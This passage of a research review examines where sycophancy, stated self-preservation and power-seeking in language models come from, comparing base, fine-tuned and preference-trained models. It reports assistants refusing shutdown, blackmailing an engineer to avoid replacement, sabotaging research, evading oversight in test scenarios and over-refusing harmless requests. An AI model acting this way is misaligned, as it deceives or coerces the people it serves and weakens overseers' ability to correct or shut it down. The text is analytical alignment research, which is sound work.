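The base models also seem to have accepted rebuttals with little regard for whether the rebuttals were correct. When a model's first answer was wrong, SycEval's rebuttal supported the correct one. Base models accepted these corrections 65 to 73 percent of the time, about as often as they accepted misleading rebuttals. This looks more like copying the latest answer in the text than trying to please someone.

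A copying habit would also help explain why SFT lowered the score on only one of the three benchmarks, SycEval. The fall came entirely from mathematics, where the share of abandoned answers dropped from 55–77 percent in the base models to 28–47 percent after SFT. On medical questions, the share rose from 61–84 percent to 80–87 percent. A model that has learned to work through a calculation can use that skill to check a rebuttal, but it may have no similar way to check a medical fact.

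### Base models that hardly ever flip

Gupta and colleagues found the opposite in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, which compared base and chat versions of five models. They used seven kinds of misleading cue, including a suggested answer, wrongly labeled examples and a fake earlier reply by the assistant. Four of the five base models almost never followed the cues, and the researchers concluded that alignment tuning largely creates the susceptibility to them.

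The suggested answer is the closest of their seven cues to Yao and colleagues' test. The table is calculated from the published counts. A case is a question that the model answered correctly without the cue and for which, when given the cue, it either kept its answer or switched to the suggested one.

| Model | Base: cases | Base: switched | Chat: cases | Chat: switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 412 | 0.5% | 2,648 | 33.8% |
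| Gemma 2 9B | 660 | 1.8% | 2,998 | 14.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 225 | 8.4% | 2,217 | 36.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 638 | 7.2% | 2,117 | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,801 | 25.4% | 2,858 | 13.2% |

This conflicts with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models flip more often than chat models when a suggestion comes before the question. The reason may be that Gupta and colleagues used identical prompts for base and chat models, which seem not to have brought out what the base models knew. Llama's base model had less than a sixth as many cases as its chat version, which would mean that it knew far fewer of the answers. But when Yao and colleagues tested the same two models on MMLU, they scored 64 and 67 percent.

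The base models may often have given the same letter regardless of the question. Such a model is right whenever that letter is correct, and no cue can change its answer. In another test, about judging decisions in hindsight, the base versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo each kept exactly 81 correct answers and never switched. Four models from different developers would be unlikely to match so exactly if they were responding to the content of the questions.

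Qwen2.5 was the exception, following suggestions more often as a base model than as a chat model. Some of its pretraining data came from earlier chat models, which may have prepared it better for a chat-style prompt. Gupta and colleagues note that their comparison can't test this.

Their evidence from inside the models is more informative than the flip counts. They trained classifiers on the base models' internal states to predict which suggestions the corresponding chat model would follow. The classifiers scored 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the suggestion removed from the prompt, they scored 0.54, so the suggestion did affect the base models' internal states. Adding most other cues made almost no difference to the scores. This agrees with Yao and colleagues that an explicit suggestion affects base models internally, even if a poorly chosen prompt keeps it from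 affecting their answers.

### What preference training adds

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training, and early evidence supported it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that agreement with a user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. They also tracked a 52-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning. It became more likely to praise work the user liked and to change its answers to suit the user, but showed no clear trend in repeating the user's mistakes.

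These experiments show that preference training can increase sycophancy. They don't show how much was there beforehand, because the measurements began with a model that had already learned to act as an assistant. Shapira and colleagues' amplification formula has the same starting point, since it describes how training changes a behavior the model already shows.

Studies of separate checkpoints suggest that DPO's effect on sycophancy depends on the training recipe. Yao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both found that DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to give way to users but made the OLMo models more likely to. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that sycophancy in OLMo 3 emerges at the DPO stage.

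That is a stronger claim than Yang and colleagues' results support, since DPO added only 3.3 points to OLMo 3's SycEval score. The results may differ because the studies challenged the models differently. Yao and colleagues describe Blank and colleagues' challenges as similar to a bare "are you sure?" SycEval uses forceful rebuttals, which overturned 60 percent of the SFT model's correct answers even before DPO. A milder challenge may show the change from DPO more clearly.

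Blank and colleagues also tested whether DPO's particular formula was responsible for the sycophancy. They trained OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint with six other methods that learn from the contrast between good and bad replies. Each produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO.

Even so, the largest changes tend to occur during SFT. Gupta and colleagues found that misleading cues overturned 5.3 percent of the OLMo 2 base model's correct answers and 57.7 percent of the SFT checkpoint's. The base figure may be too low for the reasons above, but the SFT checkpoint was clearly very easy to mislead before any preference training.

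### Sycophancy from other models

"Before preference training" is imprecise for open models, because chat models that had already had preference training wrote much of their SFT data. Flattery learned during SFT may therefore come from the preference data used to train those chat models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

Researchers searched the training data for sycophancy using a direction in each model's internal activations that separates answers that agree with the user from answers that disagree. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data and preference data had about the same average score, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets.

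It is doubtful that these scores measure sycophancy. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of math word problems, including one about a farmer, Mr. Johnson, who weighs his cows to check a news report. Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring text tends to contain named people and cheerful words. Blank and colleagues used a similar method to find and remove up to 60,000 preference examples. This had only a weak effect on OLMo 3's sycophancy, though the method worked for other behaviors.

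Blank and colleagues suggest instead that sycophancy can pass from a teacher model through data that look neutral. OLMo 3's preference data pair replies from a large model with replies from a small one. Training on the most sycophantic of these pairs did not make the model meaningfully more sycophantic than training on random pairs, although the same selection did increase sycophancy with a more ordinary preference dataset. If sycophancy can spread this way, removing flattering examples from a dataset won't be enough to keep it out, and SFT replies from a sycophantic chat model might also carry it.

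In a preliminary comparison with human writing, Yang and colleagues found that a collection of human preference data scored lower on their sycophancy direction than the SFT or preference data of any of the three models. A better test would be to fine-tune one copy of a base model on replies by people and another on replies by chat models, then challenge both. TypewriterLM, the model trained on old books and fine-tuned on replies from historical documents, could provide some of this evidence, but Luo and colleagues did not test how readily it gives way to a user.

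## Stated power-seeking and self-preservation before preference training

In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested Anthropic's models for sycophancy and also asked them about power, wealth and survival. Each question in the questionnaire had two answers, one of which favored staying switched on, keeping the model's current goals or gaining resources. Choosing that answer is stated power-seeking, and the model doesn't gain or protect anything by doing so.

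### Two-option questions about shutdown

Survival Instinct, one of the question sets from that study, is still in use. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) counts a reply as self-preserving if its final letter matches the option that resists shutdown or prefers continued operation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) similarly asks the model whether it would resist or accept a temporary shutdown required for an update.

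A model that picks at random scores 50 percent on average on such a test, and so does a model that always answers A, if the self-preserving option is A half the time. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, therefore presented every question in both orders. Scores are also noisier when a test has few questions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* has 33 on self-preservation. With that many, the score from random answers has a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points, so a score of 60 percent could easily be chance.

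Before any RLHF, Perez's smaller models scored close to 50 percent on self-preservation, while the two largest, with 22 and 52 billion parameters, scored about 60. Larger models also expressed more desire to acquire resources and to keep their goals from being changed. With more RLHF, the models more often preferred to avoid shutdown. (The doubt about what the "zero RLHF" models had been trained on applies here as well.)

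A score of 60 percent is a modest lean. The small models may have scored near 50 because they didn't understand the questions, so their scores don't show that they were indifferent to shutdown.

The reweighting formula implies that preference training could change a lean like this substantially. Suppose a model gives the self-preserving answer a probability of 60 percent, and raters' habits happen to give that answer a reward advantage of β. Its odds then rise from 1.5 to about 4.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 80 percent. This calculation assumes that the model is undecided on each question. An average of 60 percent could also come from firm answers that differ from question to question.

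### Why a text predictor might object to shutdown

People wrote most of the corpus, and most people want to stay alive and have some influence over what happens to them. A model that continues the text as a human-like speaker will tend to express those wishes. Marks and colleagues mention an internal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that becomes active when the model is threatened with shutdown and also when it reads stories in which people panic.

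The corpus also contains fiction about machines that object to being switched off. Marks and colleagues name HAL 9000 and the Terminator as bad role models for an AI system. Much nonfiction about AI risk discusses instrumental convergence, the argument that agents with very different goals would all seek survival and resources because both are useful for almost any goal. A model trained on this literature has processed many statements that an advanced AI will resist shutdown, and it can predict such resistance without having any wish to survive.

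The wording of the question also affects the score. A prompt that asks for consent to a shutdown suggests a speaker who might refuse, and this changes the weights in the mixture formula. Suppose human-like speakers would resist shutdown 90 percent of the time and obedient machines 20 percent. A model that gives human-like speakers a weight of 57 percent scores 60 on the test. If more dramatic wording raises that weight to 80 percent, the score rises to 76, even though the model's predictions for each kind of speaker haven't changed.

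### Tracing a refusal to the training text

An early version of Anthropic's assistant was told that an experiment was over and asked to consent to being shut down. It refused, and wrote that it enjoyed living and learning. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) tried to identify which training passages had influenced answers like this.

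The obvious way to test a passage's effect is to train the model again with an extra copy of it, which is far too expensive to do for millions of passages. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model:

influence = −∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹ · ∇L.

Here ∇L is the direction in which small changes to the parameters would raise the loss on the passage fastest. Training on the passage moves the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. The matrix G measures how much each change would disturb the model's other predictions, and its inverse shrinks the changes that would disturb them most. The small number λ keeps the calculation stable. ∇f describes how changes to the same parameters affect the log probability of the reply. A passage scores high if a little more training on it would make the refusal more likely.

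For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages had little to do with the subject. They shared short runs of words with the conversation, such as "continue" and "existing", and included a history of Anglican bishops in America and a news story about an Israeli coalition government. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the passages were mostly science fiction about lifelike machines, often with some wish to survive. The top passage was a scene from the sequel to *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which HAL seems lonely and asks the departing crew for reasons. The next passage, about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert, does not involve AI.

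Two other replies gave similar results. In one, the assistant planned to make paperclips and defend its factory against being shut down. The larger model's top passages for this reply were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI, while the smaller model's match was a page that repeats the word "paper" hundreds of times. In the other, the assistant gave its goals as superintelligence and resources. One of the larger model's passages explained why a robot sent to fetch coffee might disable its own off switch, while the smaller model's passage was about running a Minecraft server.

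This fits how the questionnaire results vary with model size. In both cases, small models respond to little beyond the wording, and survival themes appear only in large models.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was imitating its training text at a fairly abstract level, since they found no near-copies of its sentences there. If it had worked out for itself that shutdown would interfere with its plans, they would have expected to find passages about complex planning, and they found none. They call this weak evidence, because an ability to plan might come from a great many passages, none of which would rank among the most influential.

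The method has other weaknesses. The researchers could search only part of the corpus. The refusal came from a fine-tuned assistant, but they calculated influences on pretrained models, so the results leave out any effect of fine-tuning. Influence functions also describe small changes near the end of training, and Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that they perform poorly in most settings, partly because changes in a model's parameters don't reliably predict changes in its behavior. Finally, Grosse and colleagues started with a refusal and looked for passages that influenced it. A reply that accepted shutdown would have had influential passages too, so the lists suggest which passages contribute to a refusal, but not how often a base model would refuse.

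### Base models in scenarios written for assistants

There are few recent measurements of this. In one, Tice and colleagues found a rate of 45 percent for a base model trained on ordinary web text, slightly below chance, whereas Perez's large models were above chance. The two tests used different questions, prompts and models, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the corpus.

Most newer tests use written scenarios instead of two-option questions. InstrumentalEval has 76 scenarios in which a model might evade shutdown, copy itself, hack a system or hide what it is doing. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) runs these on both base and chat models, ending each prompt with a short instruction that either encourages or forbids such behavior. A judge model labels each reply as instrumental, not instrumental, a refusal on safety grounds, or nonsense.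 Only base models produced nonsense, which complicates comparing them with chat models. If 30 percent of a base model's replies are nonsense, its instrumental rate can't exceed 70 percent, whatever its tendencies. The paper's main measure is the difference between the instrumental rates under the two instructions, which shows how easily a model can be steered but is weak evidence of its default behavior.

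In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 scenarios to 16 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B Think. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 1, and replies scoring at least 0.5 counted as instrumental. The earliest checkpoint they tested comes after supervised fine-tuning, so they have no figure for the base model.

| Checkpoint | Instrumental replies (%) | 95% interval |
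|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.0 | 16 to 36 |
| DPO | 38.2 | 28 to 49 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1 | 34 to 58 |
| Finished model | 11.8 | 5 to 20 |

A quarter of the replies were instrumental before any preference training. DPO appears to have raised the rate, in line with what Perez's team found for RLHF, but the evidence is weak. Eighteen scenarios changed to an instrumental reply and eight changed away from one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 8 percent of the time. The evidence for a fall from the SFT model to the finished one is stronger, with 13 scenarios changing away from an instrumental reply and 3 changing to one. The finished model's reinforcement learning uses mostly checkable tasks, so it isn't comparable to training on people's preferences.

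The peak at step 200 is less reliable than the rest. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same replies, it agreed with GPT-4o on 55 percent of them at that checkpoint and 88 percent at the end. The prompts' framing may also affect the results. Alparslan and colleagues labeled 41 of the 76 prompts as overtly harmful in their framing and 44 as presenting humans as an obstacle. Their statistical checks suggest that the harmful framing doesn't explain the rise and fall, but it could still affect the level at every checkpoint.

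### Stated preferences and actions

A chat model can learn to give the approved answer about shutdown and still favor itself when making a decision. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested for this by having models judge a software upgrade rather than asking them what they want. Each model judged the same upgrade twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed replacement. A model counted as self-preserving if it argued for keeping the old system in the first role and for installing the new one in the second.

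Most of the 23 models voted for themselves in both roles in more than 40 percent of 1,000 scenarios. The rates ran from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4. All of them were chat or reasoning models. The design would suit base models, since it doesn't depend on a model's description of itself. But the paper treats 0 percent as the rational baseline, and a model that chose at random in both roles would score 25 percent. It would also vote against itself both times in 25 percent of scenarios, so the difference between the two rates would be a better measure for a base model. Even then, a model that argues for the system it has been told to be may only be playing the role well.

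Testing what a model does, rather than what it says, requires a model that can use tools, so almost no such tests involve base models. The nearest is Anthropic's work on blackmail, *Agentic misalignment*. In it, a model with access to a company's email reads, for example, that it will be replaced, and the scenario is designed to leave it no harmless way to reach its goal. In one version, the emails also reveal that the engineer in charge of replacing it is having an affair.

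In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the blackmail. Many of their experiments used the base models behind Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which they gave a small amount of generic chat training so the models could follow the format. In one comparison, the blackmail rate was 65 percent without further alignment work and 19 percent when they first trained the model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems.

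They considered three explanations: that the safety training had rewarded such behavior, that other training had generalized badly, or that the safety training didn't cover the situation and the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favor the third because almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat without tools, and misalignment fell during reinforcement learning. In a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic named internet text about evil, self-preserving AI as the probable original source of the behavior.

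The experiments support the first of these claims better than the second. Adding good examples lowered the rate of blackmail, but that would also happen if the model had learned blackmail from thrillers about people. Retraining the model on a corpus without stories about hostile AI would test more directly where the behavior came from.

The 65 percent figure is also a poor guide to ordinary use. *SysAdmin* (2026) gave frontier models routine system administration tasks and found power-seeking in 1.82 percent of them. The researchers could easily detect power-seeking when they told the models to pursue power, so the rate is probably not low because they missed it. However, these were finished chat models, and nobody seems to have tested lightly trained base models on similar tasks.

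It isn't always clear what a model's action shows. Davaripour cites a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which some frontier models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. Migliarini and colleagues note an objection from Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who think the models may have been responding to conflicting instructions.

### Which character is answering

A base model answers questions about shutdown as whichever character the prompt has introduced, just as it does with any other text it writes. If prompted as HAL, it would probably refuse to be shut down, but that doesn't show what it would write as an assistant.

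The answers still matter if the assistant is drawn from the same set of characters. Early in post-training, a model learns that the assistant is an AI, and it may then base the assistant on AI systems described in its training data. Marks and colleagues report that assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips. Stating such a goal can also affect what follows, because the model goes on to write the words and commands of a character who has that goal, and some of those commands run when the model has tools.

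Kutasov and colleagues found signs that later training improves one character's behavior more than that of others. On a test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. Models trained on the documents about Claude's principles also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

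## What text about AI does to the assistant character

When a prompt says that the model is an AI assistant, a base model has to predict what an AI assistant would do. It draws mainly on its training corpus, where AI systems appear in product reviews and research papers but also in films about murderous computers and essays on how machines might escape human control. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that such text could produce the behavior it describes, an effect known as self-fulfilling misalignment.

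By the mixture formula, writing about AI can affect the assistant even if it is rare in the pretraining data, because a prompt that opens with "You are an AI" fits that writing far better than it fits recipes or match reports. If the AI characters in that writing mostly deceive their makers, the assistant should tend to do so too by default.

In the comments on the essay, one reader proposed fine-tuning a small model on gloomy documents to see whether it became worse. Another replied that quite similar evidence already existed, and that the next step was to scatter such text through a pretraining corpus and see whether the effect stayed strong. Turner has said the hypothesis is still "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

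### Pretraining on different text about AI

Tice and colleagues ran the pretraining experiment with networks of 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on about 500 billion tokens of DCLM's web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so that the base models would know the format of the test. The researchers varied only the text about AI:

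- The ordinary corpus kept whatever the web contained.
- The filtered corpus lost every document with a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "RLHF", and every document that paired a word like "robot" with one like "kills". This blocklist flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, and the researchers filled the gap with repeats of other documents.
- Two more corpora added synthetic documents to the ordinary text, about 1 percent of the tokens. In one the AI systems misbehaved, and in the other they behaved well.

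Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 questions from material about AI safety. In one question, the model being tested is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. Of the questions, 2,671 came from blogs, essays and podcasts. For each of these questions, other language models wrote roughly 2,800 documents of each kind, such as news reports, lectures and film plots, in which an AI faces a similar choice. They wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook.

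The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned option, in percent. "Matched" questions are those with documents. The last two columns give the results after identical SFT and DPO, with a prompt that calls the model a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Text about AI | Base, matched | Base, textbook | Post-trained, matched | Post-trained, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
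| Filtered out | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining | 67 | 60 | 42 | 38 |
| Misaligned AI added after midtraining | 74 | 68 | 43 | 38 |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Aligned AI added in midtraining | 6 | 4 | 14 | 13 |
| Aligned AI added after midtraining | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

### What the misalignment scores support

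Removing text about AI lowered the base model's rate by 14 points on the matched questions and 18 on the textbook ones, so ordinary writing about AI seems to make the assistant worse. The size of the effect is less certain, because the ordinary model was the most likely of all the models to choose an answer because of its position, which pulls a score toward 50 percent.

Option order probably can't account for the whole gap, though. Suppose a model with a true rate of 31 percent chose the first option regardless of content on a fifth of the questions. It would then choose the first option 60 percent of the time, which is about as much bias as most of the prompts produced, but its measured rate would rise only to 35 percent. Another complication is that the blocklist removed not only stories about evil machines but also much other text, including documents on software, biology and the military.

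Adding documents about well-behaved AI worked far better than filtering out examples of bad behavior. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the added documents the AI considers a harmful action and decides against it, whereas the filtered model has read almost nothing about AI systems facing such choices. Combining the two methods helped only a little more than adding the documents alone. After post-training, models given the aligned documents throughout chose the misaligned option on the matched questions 7 percent of the time with the filter and 9 percent without it.

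Each matched question has thousands of documents behind it, so a low score on those questions could mostly reflect rehearsal. The 6 percent on the textbook questions is better evidence, but those questions are also fairly close to the documents. The same model wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format, drawing on the same field of writing. The aligned option is also easy to spot. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer less than 1 percent of the time as a helpful assistant and 99 percent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. In the paper's sample questions, the aligned option often admits a drawback with a phrase like "even though", so a model might do well by learning how the good answers are worded.

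The misaligned documents test Turner's hypothesis directly. Including them throughout pretraining had a weak effect, raising the rate by 6 points on the matched questions and not at all on the textbook ones. When the same kind of documents was included late in training, the rate rose by more than 20 points on both sets.

The model trained on misaligned documents throughout ended up better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that, as in the 4chan experiment, early exposure to bad behavior made that behavior easier for post-training to target. The models that saw these documents late ended up worse than the ordinary one, so the explanation works only if the exposure has to come early.

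Chance differences between training runs could also be responsible. Each corpus had only one run. The ordinary model was built on a checkpoint from an earlier project, and the models with documents throughout saw their data in a different order. The misaligned-document model's rate also fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of misaligned documents stayed the same, and the researchers found no obvious fault in their setup to explain the drop.

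The midtraining versions avoid this problem because they share the ordinary model's pretraining checkpoint. After the same post-training, the version trained on misaligned documents chose the misaligned option 42 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for ordinary text and 14 percent for aligned documents. The hypothesis predicts this order, and the result is probably the cleanest evidence for it in the paper.

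A developer may not need such documents. OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B were trained without them, and their finished chat versions chose the misaligned option 8 and 13 percent of the time, respectively, on the matched questions under the same prompt. Both had far more pretraining and fuller post-training than Tice and colleagues' models. The aligned documents may matter most where post-training barely covers the behavior in question, as was the case for Tice and colleagues' models.

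### Temperament, ability and fiction

Tice and colleagues found minimal differences between their base models on the Big Five traits of TRAIT, a personality test, which suggests that the documents did not change the assistant's whole character. Training on the aligned documents did lower scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, two of the Dark Triad traits, compared with training on the ordinary or misaligned text. (One of the paper's captions instead gives the lowest scores to a model trained on misaligned documents, which may be an error.) The filtered model scored higher on these traits, closer to what random answers would produce, perhaps because it had learned little about how an AI should behave.

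Post-training then removed most of the Dark Triad differences, and the Big Five scores stayed similar across the aligned-document models, with high conscientiousness and agreeableness. So the documents seem to have taught the models something fairly narrow about what an AI does when it could deceive someone or gain power, without changing their general temperament.

The added text modestly reduced the models' ability. After post-training, the average score on seven benchmarks was 49 percent for the ordinary model, 45 for the model with aligned documents throughout and 47 for the model with aligned documents late. The model with aligned documents throughout had the largest drops, from 85 to 74 percent on easy science questions and from 66 to 55 on everyday physical reasoning. The model with misaligned documents throughout averaged 46, so good behavior in particular doesn't seem to cause the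 drop. Some of the drop may be noise, since there was only one run per corpus.

Tice and colleagues also tried fiction during midtraining. They used one set of stories adapted from out-of-copyright books to include a kindly AI, such as a steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn, and another about a virtuous character whose name was a special token. Neither set had nearly as much effect as the documents written around the test scenarios. Most of the text in novels is plot and scenery, and these stories seldom involved the high-stakes decisions in the questions. The special-token stories did have some effect when the prompt told the model that it was that character, which suggests that pretraining text can shape a character that nobody has called an AI assistant.

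### Putting the assistant's own voice in the corpus

Researchers had changed pretraining text to influence model behavior before, mostly to reduce harmful output. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak and colleagues, 2023) trained models on text marked with control sequences, so that the models learned to associate a label with the kind of text people prefer. To train a family of models called SafeLM, *Safety Pretraining* (Maini and colleagues, 2025) filtered web text, rephrased unsafe documents as safer narratives, added refusals and moral lessons, and tagged harmful content with a special token.

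Minder and colleagues compared SafeLM with their own small models. SafeLM was better at resisting attacks meant to extract harmful answers, but it also refused 33 percent of harmless requests, about twice the rate of the other models. When the researchers applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, it refused 17 percent of harmless requests and the attacks succeeded more often. At least part of SafeLM's caution must therefore have come from its original post-training.

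Synthetic persona pretraining makes the assistant a speaker in the corpus by adding its first-person moral comments to documents. The comments follow a written list of values, called a constitution, and cite its articles where they apply. Half of the commented text is harmful and half is harmless, as judged by a classifier. The comments average 53 tokens, and each responds only to the part of the document before it.

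A special token that stands for the assistant comes before every comment and later opens the assistant's turn in chat. In terms of the mixture formula, the token creates a prompt that only one writer in the corpus fits, so there is much less guesswork about which character the assistant is.

One experiment compared five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, all with the same post-training: one had no comments, one was not trained on the harmful documents, and three had comments from the start, at the end, or both. The versions with early comments did best on a test of whether the model follows the constitution, while adding comments only at the end had little effect. On the hardest questions, the version with comments from the start scored 14 points higher than the version with comments only at the end.

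Starting early helped the larger model more. It gave that model a 19-point lead in moral dilemmas after 500 billion tokens of pretraining, compared with about 4 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The comparison covers only two models, with one run each, and the researchers don't know whether the trend continues.

The strongest evidence that the chat model retained something from pretraining comes from a test in which the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a given article of the constitution, then asked questions that should bring it up. The model with early comments still cited the missing articles at 21 percent of its usual rate, averaged over five articles, while the model without comments never cited them. Citing a rule is easier than acting on it, but the model can only have learned of these articles in pretraining.

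In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, only first-person comments improved much on ordinary text in the constitution test. Third-person comments and plain summaries barely helped. Yet Tice and colleagues found a large effect from documents that describe AI systems in the third person. The results may differ because their documents directly describe what an AI does in situations like those in the test, while nothing in a third-person remark about a web page connects the values it expresses with the assistant.

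Further training weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it. After 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, every version did worse on the constitution test and in the dilemmas, but those with early comments still did better than the rest. All versions also became less resistant to harmful requests, and one set of attacks succeeded 20 to 60 percent of the time, up from about 2 percent. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples restored both the scores and the resistance.

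One weakness of the study is that the same language model wrote the comments and the post-training replies, so the two match unusually closely. The researchers also inferred the models' values from log probabilities, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely. They haven't tested whether the persona survives reinforcement learning.

### Larger models and less familiar tests

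OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents, another on the same number of tokens of the misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then had the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, with no safety training.

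The copies scored in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, though the gaps were smaller. This pattern did not hold on tests less like the documents. The seven chat tests included one built from real ChatGPT conversations that tend to draw out deception. The two copies trained on the documents scored about the same on five of the seven. On the other two, the aligned copy did better on a blackmail scenario and the misaligned copy on a benchmark about sustained concern for people's well-being. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly on agentic tests of secret rule-breaking and cheating at impossible coding tasks.

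Both copies trained on documents did at least as well as the third on every chat test, which is hard to explain if the model only imitates the AI characters it has read about. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind make alignment failures more salient to the model, so it learns good behavior faster during reinforcement learning. This would also help explain why Tice and colleagues' model was better aligned after post-training when it had seen misaligned documents throughout pretraining. A more worrying possibility is that the documents taught the models to recognize when they are being tested.

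Anthropic had more success with different documents. Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate using documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems. These had nothing to do with the blackmail scenario, so overlap is less of a concern than in Tice and colleagues' result. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took several snapshots of a smaller Claude model with different document and chat training, then gave each the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The snapshots that began better aligned remained better aligned throughout.

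*Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of why good stories about AI might help. When Claude falls back on its pretraining in an unfamiliar situation, it "views the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story". Training on good stories would then change what Claude expects an AI in such a story to do.

Anthropic now includes constitutional documents in Claude's training. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail on this test, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time. The improvement can't be attributed to the documents alone, because Anthropic also changed its chat data and reinforcement learning. In one experiment, training on examples of Claude declining to misbehave lowered the average rate of misbehavior on three such tests only from 22 to 15 percent, but adding Claude's reasoning about its values to the replies lowered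 it to 3 percent. Training on just 3 million tokens of Claude advising users who face ethical dilemmas worked equally well.

OpenAI and Anthropic used different documents, models and later training, so their results don't contradict each other outright. OpenAI's experiment included no safety training, which may matter a good deal. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which statement of principles their midtraining documents discussed. If documents work mainly by shaping how a model interprets later examples of good behavior, they should have little effect when no such examples follow.

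### When later examples disagree

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how much contradiction this kind of training can withstand. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter based on fairness, and another described clerks who maximize profit. They midtrained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about one kind of clerk, then trained it on 8,192 sample decisions in which both motives lead to the same choice.

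When the researchers then tested the model on cases where the motives conflict, it followed the charter 90 percent of the time if it had read about charter clerks, and chose profit 92 percent of the time if it had read about the others. Text about AI had determined which motive the model followed when the examples left this open. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favored profit over the charter, the first figure fell from 90 to 13 percent. The reverse change cut the second figure from 92 to 46 percent.

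Those 164 examples, 2 percent of the fine-tuning data, are its only evidence about which motive is right, because the other 98 percent fit both motives equally well. Suppose a profit-seeking clerk would make the choice shown in such an example 90 percent of the time and a charter-following clerk 10 percent of the time. Each example then multiplies the odds in favor of profit by nine, so seven of them would overturn a prior of a million to one against it. The result is therefore compatible with the persistence that Tice and colleagues found, because their post-training contained little about deception or power-seeking that could contradict the documents.

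The documents' effect also extended only partly to rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. The charter has seven clauses, and the researchers left two of them out of fine-tuning. Training on documents about the charter raised the large model's compliance with those two clauses from 19 to 53 percent, and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 26 to 37 percent. Compliance fell when the researchers replaced documents showing clerks obeying the two clauses with general descriptions of such clerks. These results are limited evidence that a written constitution will cover situations nobody has thought to demonstrate, and the setting is artificial and most conditions had a single run.

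In a separate test, Baines and colleagues replaced the sample decisions with reinforcement learning, using a model that answered without reasoning first. The charter documents then raised charter-following by only 8 points. A version that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew.

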